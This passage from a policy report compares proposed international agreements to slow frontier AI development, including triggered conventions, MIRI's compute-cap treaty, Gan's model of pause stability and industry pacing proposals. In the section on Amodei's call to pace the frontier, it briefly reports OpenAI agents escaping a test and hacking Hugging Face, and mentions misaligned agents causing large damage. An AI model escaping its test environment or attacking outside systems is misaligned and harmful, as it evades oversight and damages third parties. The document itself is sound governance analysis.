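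State A would lose little by pausing for a month. If it is eight months ahead, it would still be at least seven months ahead even if State B refused to take part. State B would have a harder choice between continuing, which would gain it up to a month on State A, and pausing so that it could comment on treaties that State A would largely write. It might well accept because the treaties would deal with weapons and resources that matter to it, but it would have more reason to accept if it were offered a vote. Inspectors would also have to be in place before the pause, because if they needed two weeks to confirm that State B had paused, its delegates would miss half the convention.

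MacAskill discusses several objections, including a dilemma that applies to any triggered agreement. If leaders see the intelligence explosion coming, they will act without a convention, and if they do not, they will not pause when a panel tells them to. He replies that advocates can make leaders much more likely to see it coming. A triggered agreement would probably also help leaders who are worried but unsure, because they would find it easier to act on an agreed signal than to pick a moment themselves.

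He accepts that the plan works best if the acceleration takes many months or a few years. Delegates would arrive too late if it took only days, and ordinary politics could cope if it took decades. He also concedes that a leader only a few months ahead might find even a one-month pause too long, and that the pause would give rivals an extra month to steal the leader's model weights.

A commenter on the forum pointed out that MacAskill's post does not discuss what happens if there is never an intelligence explosion. Governments might wait for one while smaller dangers accumulate, or the panel might declare one too early because AI had passed a benchmark, even though progress was clearly not exploding. The commenter also thought that many leaders would see the treaty as a waste of time, while others might make larger concessions because they never expected to have to honour them. MacAskill's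 design limits this last problem because a one-month pause is a small concession.

In its introduction to *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought, the research organisation that first published the note, describes most of the work as part of a line of research it does not plan to pursue. Forethought also calls it unclear, in its summary of the convention, whether enforcement would work in practice. MacAskill thinks the most compelling alternative is to regulate as soon as possible.

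### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a story about what the group thinks governments should do. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the United States and China in the story make a deal in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. During the pause both sides declare their computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited facilities.

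Plan A's full pause begins when AI reaches the level of top human experts, but the slowdown before it doesn't depend on a trigger. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without a deal, so the two countries must already have been slowing development for years before the pause. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. The blog Planned Obsolescence describes the plan as an arms control deal in which the two governments jointly regulate frontier AI, so that neither has to worry about the other cutting corners.

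Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project, told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers" and that people need to avoid AI's risks if they want its benefits. Semafor also reported criticism from accelerationists, who reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. A better trigger would not persuade them, because they doubt the danger.

Gan, an economist, built a model to test whether a pause like Plan A's could last. Such a pause is hard to sustain because countries keep installing chips even while they aren't using them to advance AI. In his model, computing power doubles every six months, so it grows sixteenfold in two years. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a country that cheated after two years could do research four times as fast as at the start. Its rival would have less time to discover the cheating and respond.

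At the start of the pause, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, but after two years it needs only 5.7 months. Deterring a secret advance therefore takes more monitoring as the pause continues, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to about 32 months, a little over half of Plan A's five years. If both countries do matched and verified safety research, they gain more from cooperating, which extends the 19-month limit to about 26 months even if monitoring costs stay the same.

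Gan describes his numbers as illustrative, and several come from the AI Futures Project's worked example. He also assumes how much each country values leadership and safety, so the 19 months is not a forecast. Still, the general point seems right, and it applies to any agreement with a long pause. The Observatory's 2025 paper recommends several ways of tracking chips but no limit on how many a country may have. MacAskill's convention largely avoids the problem because it is short, and at Gan's rate computing power would grow by only about 12 per cent in a month.

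### How the triggers compare

The proposals that keep their main restraint dormant differ most in what sets it off and whom it binds.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who declares it | What follows | Whom it binds | Left blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing (2023) | Evaluations reveal a dangerous capability | Whoever runs the evaluations | Developers pause together | AI developers | Duties between states |
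| Conditional treaty, original article (2024) | AI comes too close to loss of control | AI safety institutes | A halt to potentially unsafe training | Signatories, including at least the US and China | How close is too close; how to verify the halt |
| Conditional treaty, longer paper (2025) | A model above the compute threshold poses an unacceptable risk | AI safety institutes | The state pauses that model | Signatories, ideally including their armed forces | The threshold; disputes between institutes; how a pause ends |
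| US–China version (2025) | Models come too close to causing global threats | A network of institutes that includes China | Restrictions on unsafe development | The US and China first | How the network votes; what counts as too close |
| Intelligence explosion convention (2026) | An intelligence explosion begins | An expert panel | A one-month pause and treaty negotiations | The US, and others that choose to pause | The benchmarks; who appoints the panel; how to verify a pause |

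None of these proposals uses a measured level of AI research automation as its trigger. MacAskill's comes closest because his definition of an intelligence explosion includes faster AI progress, but his suggested indicators also cover investment and the economy. Economic figures would probably lag. Under coordinated pausing, evaluations might look for several capabilities, including the ability to develop AI.

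The Observatory's versions rely on loss of control and other general risks. An institute could still treat research automation as evidence of loss-of-control risk, because the list of associated capabilities that Scholefield and colleagues cite includes AI development. The institute would have to argue in each case that the automation made the risk unacceptable.

A trigger based on automation would be easier to measure than one based on the probability of losing control. Companies already publish the share of their research that AI leads, and inspectors could at least check a sample of the records. Loss of control on the scale Barten fears has never happened, so an institute would have to estimate its probability from indirect evidence. The estimate might become convincing only when little time remained.

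The risk of false alarms is a reason to prefer the Observatory's approach. AI could lead half of all research while people remained firmly in control and progress continued at its usual pace. A treaty triggered by automation would then impose an unnecessary slowdown. The sceptic in the earlier worked example would refuse to sign if such false alarms occurred in more than about 8 per cent of cases without danger. A combined rule might work better. It could start joint evaluations automatically when automation reached a set level, and begin the slowdown only if the evaluators found evidence of acceleration or weakening control.

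All the proposals for agreements between states have experts decide whether the threshold has been crossed, but none explains how governments would choose those experts. In an agreement between two countries, a government would probably care more about this choice than about the benchmarks, because a panel dominated by the other country's scientists could declare the threshold crossed when it suited that country. Splitting the panel evenly would be fairer but could easily lead to deadlock.

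None of these proposals specifies how long the agreement would last before it is triggered. Finke notes that START had a 15-year term, after which the parties were to agree on a five-year extension. An AI treaty with a fixed term could expire before it was triggered, and a government that had become reluctant to take part could avoid its obligations by letting the treaty lapse.

Research automation drew more direct calls for action in September 2026. During the UN General Assembly, three organisations used AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) to urge governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Four days later, Brakel's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute called for pressure on AI companies to limit its use immediately.

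## The case for binding limits now

Some advocates of an international AI agreement think states should start limiting frontier development as soon as they can, without waiting for a milestone. The most detailed such proposal comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. The team published its draft agreement in November 2025 and a short summary in May 2026. It wants to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks, until researchers know how to build it safely. In its view, even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt that might last decades. Its arguments against waiting don't depend on a risk that high, and some are strongest when the milestone is AI research automation.

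### Why a trigger may come too late

Nobody knows how capable AI must become before it is dangerous. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the MIRI agreement, point out that before training a model, developers cannot confidently predict what it will be able to do. Negotiators who pick a milestone are guessing that it comes before the danger point, and if they are wrong, the duties begin too late. An alarming but survivable accident might correct them, but MIRI's *Summary* of *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that there is no guarantee of such a "warning shot".

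The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* carries a related draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It advises against smaller steps that only keep open the option of a later halt. It says the situation may not "get much clearer before it's too late".

A limit on training compute is also a guess, but negotiators can base it on experience with existing models. Scher and colleagues report that models trained with about 10^22 FLOP have so far seemed harmless. No one has comparable experience with a developer whose AI leads half of its research.

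A slowdown triggered by research automation also starts just as enforcement becomes harder. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips connected by fast cables, which inspectors can look for. Running a finished model, known as inference, is harder to police because the same chips can be used to serve customers or to design the next model. Once a model can do much of the work of AI research, states have to control how people use it as well as what they train.

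Outsiders may not notice that a developer has reached the milestone. METR relied on Anthropic's internal data, which it examined from August to October 2026, to find that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. It gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times and attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times, and METR's was higher because it included unreleased models. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

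Anthropic's own assessment would have been a poor substitute for this inspection. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, in part because the argument did not account for the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. A treaty could answer much of this objection by requiring every developer to give evaluators the access that Anthropic gave METR. But Anthropic invited METR in, and a developer in a rival state might try to keep inspectors out.

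Verification systems also take a long time to build. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip-based monitoring able to withstand covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Fitting it to existing chips could take another year or two. Meanwhile, chips spread to more places, and governments that probably have no large secret AI facilities today may decide to build some.

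Better algorithms make the inspectors' job harder still. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and inspectors would have to find clusters a hundred times smaller. The title of a December 2025 post by MIRI suggests that the rate might be 60-fold a year, which would shorten the same fall to less than 14 months. MIRI expects the same trends to make it harder to stop projects in countries that never join.

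### The compute cap of 2023

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* was probably the first of these drafts to set out full treaty articles. Its two limits would apply as soon as the treaty entered into force. States would ban every AI system above 10^24 FLOP (the Moratorium Threshold). Developers of systems between 10^21 FLOP (the Danger Threshold) and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they had suitable safeguards, such as information security, risk assessments and outside audits. States would review the thresholds at least once a year and expect to lower them as algorithms improved.

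The ban covers possession and use as well as development. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 with more than 10^25 FLOP, so it would have had to withdraw the model if the United States had joined.

The draft is weak on enforcement. The parties only promise to negotiate the creation of an agency to verify compliance, and until it exists they report their own large concentrations of chips. The treaty enters into force 60 days after any two states ratify it, so two small countries with no frontier developers could bring it into force without affecting AI development.

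A more useful provision requires each state to write an emergency response plan and regularly test that it can stop a training run or cut off access to a dangerous model. A triggered agreement could require these tests from the first day, since a government that has never stopped a training run will probably be slow to do it when the trigger fires.

### The MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues build their agreement around the United States and China, which would form the first Executive Council and decide by consensus. A technical body would run inspections and adjust the thresholds, subject to a veto by either country. Its director could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Other countries would join later to gain access to supervised computing and avoid trade restrictions.

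The agreement sets these limits on training:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approved techniques only, and written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of models that predate the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The ban is strict enough that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, could not train another model like its V3, which used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. But people could keep using existing models, which makes the agreement much less disruptive than the 2023 cap. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. Developers had openly released the weights of many of them, so a ban on using them would have been unenforceable.

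The parties would enforce these limits by controlling chips. Within 120 days they would move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. A cluster of 16 would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so someone with a small undeclared cluster could not easily break the ban. Inspectors would use cameras and power measurements, and would rerun some computations to check what the operators had declared. If they could not verify what a set of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch it off. Data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find, but Scher and colleagues admit that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

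They would also restrict research, which they concede is normally a bad idea. Without this restriction, better algorithms would undermine any limit on compute, usually gradually but sometimes in a single jump. The transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. States would ban or supervise research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, spreads training across many small sites or improves AI chips. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis could continue.

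To check compliance, the two countries would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough to make such monitoring conceivable. A handful of people working on an unfamiliar approach with ordinary computers could still escape notice.

Under MIRI's terms, a state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and use that time to surrender or disable its large chip clusters. If it then tries to build superintelligence, the other members may respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. In the invented agreement between States A and B, by contrast, a state could leave after four months with all its chips. MIRI's terms would deter withdrawal much better, but they would make governments more reluctant to sign.

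The inspection rules have a serious gap. The Executive Council must agree by consensus to inspect a suspected secret site, so at the start the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own territory. Each would still have its intelligence services and access to the technical body's data, but if those sources raised suspicions without settling them, it would have no guaranteed way to send inspectors in. The sister draft handles this better because its 15-member council approves inspections by majority vote.

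METR's findings at Anthropic have also weakened one of the agreement's assumptions. Scher and colleagues focused on training partly because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that existing models could do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. If AI already accounts for most of Anthropic's extra speed, a ban on large training runs would leave very useful research assistants in operation. The parties would have to check that nobody was using them for forbidden research, the kind of monitoring Scher and colleagues had hoped to avoid. This supports their warning about delay, but it also means their draft probably needs stronger controls on inference before anyone signs it.

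### Phases that wait for readiness

MIRI does not expect governments to adopt all this at once. Scher and colleagues describe six stages, which they call a "hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation":

1. The United States and China renounce the first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, begin tracking chips and start research on verification.
2. They open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential information once a year and notify each other before major training runs.
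3. They negotiate limits on training and research while testing ways to verify how chips are used.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers work on making superintelligence safe, and governments prepare for its effects on society.
6. The world builds superintelligence using what it has learned.

"Binding limits now" therefore means binding limits at stage four. As in a triggered agreement, the heaviest duties take effect later, but here the timing depends on when governments are ready. The two countries have to trust each other enough to exchange information, agree on terms and find verification methods that work. No stage is triggered by AI reaching a certain level of capability.

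Waiting for readiness prevents limits from taking effect before anyone can check compliance, but the parties may never become ready. If verification tests disappoint, or one government stalls the talks, AI can become far more capable without anyone having to act. A capability trigger sets a deadline based on AI progress. MIRI could partly make up for the lack of such a deadline by adding dates to its stages, but it gives none.

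MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, published in May 2026, lists several things that might create the political will for it, including an alarming crisis or near miss. If a crisis persuades governments, the MIRI plan will also have had a trigger, but one that nobody chose or defined beforehand. Scher and colleagues seem to see some value in planning for this, since they recommend funding research on "trigger points" for safety measures.

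### How far AI could advance during activation

A triggered agreement takes time to activate, from detecting the milestone to imposing the limits. If activation takes *T* months and AI's time horizon doubles every *d* months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) before the limits take effect. For example, if activation takes twelve months and the horizon doubles every four months, the horizon becomes eight times as long.

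METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubles every seven months, which *METR Time Horizons* converts to growth of about 3.3 times a year. A common estimate for recent models is four months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that puts the latest doubling time at 3.6 months. The table shows how much the horizon would grow during activations of different lengths.

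| Doubling time | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1.8× | 3.2× | 10× | 102× |
| 4 months | 1.7× | 2.8× | 8× | 64× |
| 7 months | 1.3× | 1.8× | 3.3× | 11× |

Faisal reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that length doubles every four months, they would be able to finish tasks of about eight working weeks by the end of a twelve-month activation period. If it doubles every seven months, as it used to, they would reach just over three weeks. Shortening the activation period to six months would limit growth to 2.8 times even at the four-month rate, so it would help slightly more than a return to the seven-month rate. States also have much more control over the length of the activation period than over the pace of AI progress.

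In the invented agreement, the slowdown begins six weeks after the finding. At the four-month doubling rate, the horizon would grow by about a quarter by then, or by about half if the data were already a month old. Both increases are far smaller than an eightfold one, but both figures depend on the commission reaching its finding without a dispute and on inspectors being ready to start work.

### What a time horizon leaves out

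METR finds it increasingly difficult to design suitable test tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also say that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Their evaluations cover public models, so a developer's best internal system could be more capable.

Most of the progress is on tasks with checkable answers. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is probably more like these tasks than like fixing a bug, so a long time horizon does not show that AI can run a research programme.

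Horizons in actual work also appear to be much shorter. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update, that its agents succeeded on 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a 50 per cent horizon of a few hours at most, less than a tenth of a working week. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons inside OpenAI have also grown much more slowly than METR's trend predicts. OpenAI's figures still show rapid improvement, with success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rising from 13 to 35 per cent between March and October.

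The arithmetic shows only that AI can change a great deal between a finding and a slowdown. An eightfold longer horizon would not make AI eight times as dangerous or research eight times as fast. For people who think the danger point could lie anywhere in that range, the possible change is enough reason not to wait. Anyone who expects poor judgement to hold AI back for years will be less worried.

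### What supporters of triggers reply

The strongest reply is that an immediate limit protects nobody if no major power accepts it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. Like the sceptic in the earlier worked example, a government that refuses MIRI's agreement might still sign a conditional one such as the Observatory's treaty. MIRI replies that political will can appear suddenly. That is true, but a government willing to sign something today may be less willing next year.

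Limits that start too early also do harm. If states had adopted the 10^24 FLOP cap in 2023, people would have lost the benefits of every larger model released since then, and so far none of those models has caused a disaster on the scale the treaty was meant to prevent. The public might have concluded that the pause was pointless and refused a later one. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent would accept that harm, since people can recover from a delay in new technology but not from extinction. For someone who puts the chance at one in a million, waiting for more evidence makes more sense.

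Supporters can also set the trigger low to allow for the delay before limits take effect. If activation takes *T* months and the horizon doubles every *d* months, limits meant to apply at a horizon of *H* need a trigger at *H* divided by 2^(*T*/*d*). Suppose states want to stop at tasks of 320 hours, or eight working weeks. With a twelve-month activation and a four-month doubling time, the trigger should be 40 hours. If the doubling time turned out to be three months, the horizon would reach 640 hours by the time the limits took effect, twice what the states intended. An even lower trigger could guard against this, but the sceptical party would then see a greater risk of a slowdown it considers unnecessary.

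How well this works depends mainly on how much of the verification system exists before the trigger fires. If states start building it only then and need two years, they would have to set the trigger at five hours, which the best models passed about a year ago if the horizon doubles every four months. If inspectors are already in place and activation takes three months, the trigger can be about 190 hours. If the horizon then doubled every three months instead of four, it would reach about 380 hours instead of 320 by the end of activation, a much smaller error.

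## The case for preparing without a fixed trigger

A third group of advocates wants governments to put inspectors in place first, so that they can slow frontier AI development together, and to decide later what event should start the slowdown. Verification tools take years to develop, and states will need them whichever threshold they choose. Evidence about AI research automation is also accumulating quickly, so a threshold chosen in a year or two should be better than one chosen now. People who cannot agree on a threshold can still work together on the tools.

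### What the letter from AI employees asks for

The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government only to support international work on tools for pacing. The signatories don't ask any company to slow down now, or say who should decide when to slow down and on what evidence. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying that "they don't want a pause". They want to be able to slow down at some point, with support from a third party.

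On the day it appeared, the letter had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reprints figures suggesting that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed by that evening, compared with 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. Senior people were much more likely to sign, and those who did included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter. The most obvious absence was Elon Musk's xAI.

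People with very different aims could sign the letter because its request was vague. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI signatory opposed stopping and promised to fight a permanent pause. These two would probably never have agreed on a threshold. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter should have asked for the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. thezvi preferred Soares's wording but expected that many signatories would not have signed a letter with the word "stop" in it.

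### Offers that depend on rivals

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had made a more specific offer in June. The company wrote that if there were systems for verifying a slowdown, it expected to slow down or temporarily pause, provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. That is weaker than a promise. Anthropic also explained that it would not go first because pausing alone, which it could do immediately, would mainly change which company was in the lead. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that secretly carried on could overtake everyone who had stopped.

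The offer depends on what rivals do, and no AI milestone would activate it. Suppose all the developers in States A and B have made the same offer. Each has said it will keep slowing down if the others do, but they could also all keep racing without breaking their word. They would still need a signal to move from one to the other, such as a date, a joint decision or a milestone. Anthropic writes that a credible pause requires specifying what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but it doesn't propose answers.

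OpenAI made a similar call that month. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*, the company wanted an international organisation that could coordinate action, including slowing frontier development "when needed".

Rivals may doubt the motives behind such offers. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a commentary from Fudan University in China, points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, days before it published its offer. A government that already suspects the leading company of trying to protect its position will probably want to see the verification system before it takes the offer seriously.

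By September Amodei wanted more than an option. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower gains in AI capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. He had two main reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and in July OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported, he thought misaligned agents might be able to cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months. He believed that even an extra year or two, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

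1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company follows the safety practices it claims to follow, and they report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
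3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian states where they can. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* notes his caveat that it would be hard to verify whether those states were complying.

None of these steps depends on reaching a milestone. The first would be useful under any kind of agreement, because embedded evaluators could supply the evidence needed to apply a trigger. But Amodei also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restrictions on chip exports to China. In the invented agreement, State B would have little reason to accept a condition like this, because it would allow State A to speed up again whenever State B came close to catching up.

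Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that developers should pace the frontier and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk replied that "Dario is right". Neither reply endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. In November, Amodei (2026) published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which added proposed principles for AI legislation and described steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

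### The Institute for Progress proposal

IFP has done the most to turn pacing into a policy. Under its proposal, experts would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If an activity exceeded its threshold, the government would encourage developers to shift resources to safety work and to spreading existing AI. AI could still improve much faster than it does today. The aim is to keep jumps like that of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with much stronger hacking abilities than its predecessors, from happening every week or every day.

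IFP leaves the thresholds open. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main AI testing agency, to draft guidelines that include thresholds, if-then commitments, required levels of human oversight and plans for moving researchers and computing power. IFP does not argue that automation already justifies pacing, or that anyone should commit to particular guidelines. If a threshold were breached, the government would only consider shifting resources. IFP thinks most of the value lies in making government and industry plan for the aftermath of explosive growth in capabilities.

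IFP offers four kinds of threshold as illustrations:

- Models improve faster than a set rate on tests they have not yet mastered.
- An AI system develops an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption.
- Someone uses AI to design and make an effective biological weapon with a small investment in commercial equipment.
- Misaligned AI causes more than a set amount of harm over a given period.

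Only the first one tracks acceleration. The other three would show that a serious danger had already arrived, which may be too late for a measure meant to buy time. So IFP's guidelines would need a good deal of work before they could provide early warning.

Its criteria for choosing policies in the meantime are more developed. A measure should:

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
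- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if research automation never becomes dangerous
- avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries
- avoid creating a regulatory body that people are likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

The third criterion matters most for winning over sceptics, who would refuse an agreement with burdensome ongoing duties. A government that expects no intelligence explosion could still favour better defences against hacking and disease, because they are useful anyway. Monitoring tools for AI chips are harder to justify on those grounds, although IFP suggests that companies could also use them to prove to each other that they had not trained on dangerous biology data.

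IFP estimates that, even on optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. It proposes a consortium of government, industry and philanthropists to develop the technology, including meters that infer from a data centre's power use whether it is training models or running them. In one planned competition, teams would receive small clusters of chips and make mock agreements about how to use them. They could then win prizes for breaking an agreement without detection or for proving that another team had broken one. IFP admits that the contestants would be less capable than a major state's intelligence services, but governments would still learn much more about whether verification works than they could from negotiating over it. Without better tools, they would have to rely on intrusive inspections or shut down data centres, and pacing AI development could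 in practice mean pausing it.

Two of IFP's 23 recommendations concern international cooperation. In recommendation 22, IFP proposes that the United States use its AI dialogue with China, announced in 2026, to develop common guidelines for automated research. The two countries would also discuss which verification technologies they might use, and whether they or a third party should do the auditing. IFP cites the safety commitments that American and Chinese companies signed in Seoul in 2024 as a precedent.

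Recommendation 23 would involve other countries with national AI institutes. Ten of them, counting the European Union as one, already belong to an international network for measuring and evaluating AI. IFP wants the network to work with non-members that have similar institutes, such as China, on guidelines and verification. American and Chinese developers use large amounts of computing power in third countries, so a system that covered only the United States and China would leave a large gap. Both recommendations would produce guidelines and technical capacity without obliging any state to slow down.

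Another part of IFP's plan could make this cooperation harder. IFP wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and stronger action against Chinese companies that train models on the outputs of American ones. It thinks these policies could, at best, extend the American lead from about eight months to more than two years. A longer lead would make it safer for the United States to slow down and would strengthen its negotiating position, but it would also give China more reason to see pacing as a way to keep it behind. IFP replies that the United States and the Soviet Union verified nuclear agreements while competing elsewhere. This offers some reassurance about verification, but it does not show that China would accept a slowdown that preserved a two-year gap.

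### Two ways to begin with China

*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, published by the American think tank Center for American Progress in September 2026, called for the two governments to start discussing the conditions for a slowdown immediately. It proposed five results for their talks: an emergency line for AI safety, regular working-group meetings on pacing, a commitment to publish research on alignment and control, a joint presidential statement, and an attempt to define a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI that would require them to pace development in the future.

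This definition would serve part of the purpose of a trigger, because the governments would settle what kind of danger justified a slowdown before they had to decide whether to have one. They would still have to choose who determines that such a danger exists and what each side must then do. The phrase came from a post by Chinese state television, which wanted to distinguish genuine threats from technological competition. Using China's phrase might make the talks easier, and the Center for American Progress sensibly suggests starting with a narrow definition that the two sides can expand. It concedes that a government can always find a way to avoid agreeing on a definition.

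In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, published by the Brookings Institution in July, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) made a much more limited proposal: regular exchanges between technical experts on how to test models and reduce specific risks, such as hacking and weapons misuse. Neither government would bargain or give anything up. The governments might eventually discuss red lines, but only after building some trust, and MacCarthy and Schonander argued that they should not aim for a binding treaty or even shared norms.

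MacCarthy and Schonander base their modest aims on a 2024 meeting in Geneva, where the United States sent mainly technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion turned to politics and trade. They prefer what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action, in which each side adopts a safety measure because it considers the measure worthwhile. In 2024, for example, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, although neither made his policy depend on the other's.

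Parallel action suits measures that a country would want whatever its rival did, such as testing whether its own companies' models can attack its power grid. A slowdown is different because each side mainly wants to slow down if the other does. MacCarthy and Schonander's approach rules out this kind of reciprocal restraint, so it could not produce a coordinated slowdown or make use of Anthropic's offer. It might still help later negotiators, who would start with tests that experts from both countries already understood.

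### Whether anyone would use the option

Critics worry that governments will build the ability to slow down and then never find the right moment to use it. Events in the summer of 2026 partly support this worry. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training but, according to the Center for American Progress, largely restarted it once they had strengthened their safeguards. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that by early September Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI was writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Amodei's call for a slowdown followed within days. But on 8 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said "We can't pause", because China would not.

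Within seven weeks of asking for an option, two of the letter's most senior signatories thought it was time, or nearly time, to use it. The government they had asked for help disagreed, and there was no agreed condition they could appeal to. The tools did not exist yet either, so this was not a full test of the idea, but it shows how easily people who all supported preparation can disagree over timing.

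A written trigger might not have settled the matter. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face attack might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed this. But outsiders could at least point to a published threshold and ask the company why that threshold had not been met.

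Leaving the timing open also gives a great deal of power to whoever makes the decision. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, wanted democratic processes to determine the pace, which he said would require companies to disclose much more. The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws did not want to wait for that. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September, they told frontier laboratories to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately.

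Chan, Winter and colleagues come somewhat closer to a trigger in their paper on intelligence explosions, which advises activating prepared measures as evidence emerges. Governments could still spend months arguing about whether they had enough evidence.

In the earlier worked example, each party loses 20 by slowing down but averts a loss of 50, so it gains 30 if it slows down when the danger arrives. Suppose that governments with an open option would slow down in only 30 per cent of the cases with danger, and never in those without it. A fixed trigger fires in 80 per cent of the cases with danger, but also in 10 per cent of those without it. These rates are invented, and the burden of preparation is the same either way.

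| Party | Chance of danger | Open option | Fixed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 5% | +0.45 | −0.7 |
| Worried party | 60% | +5.4 | +13.6 |

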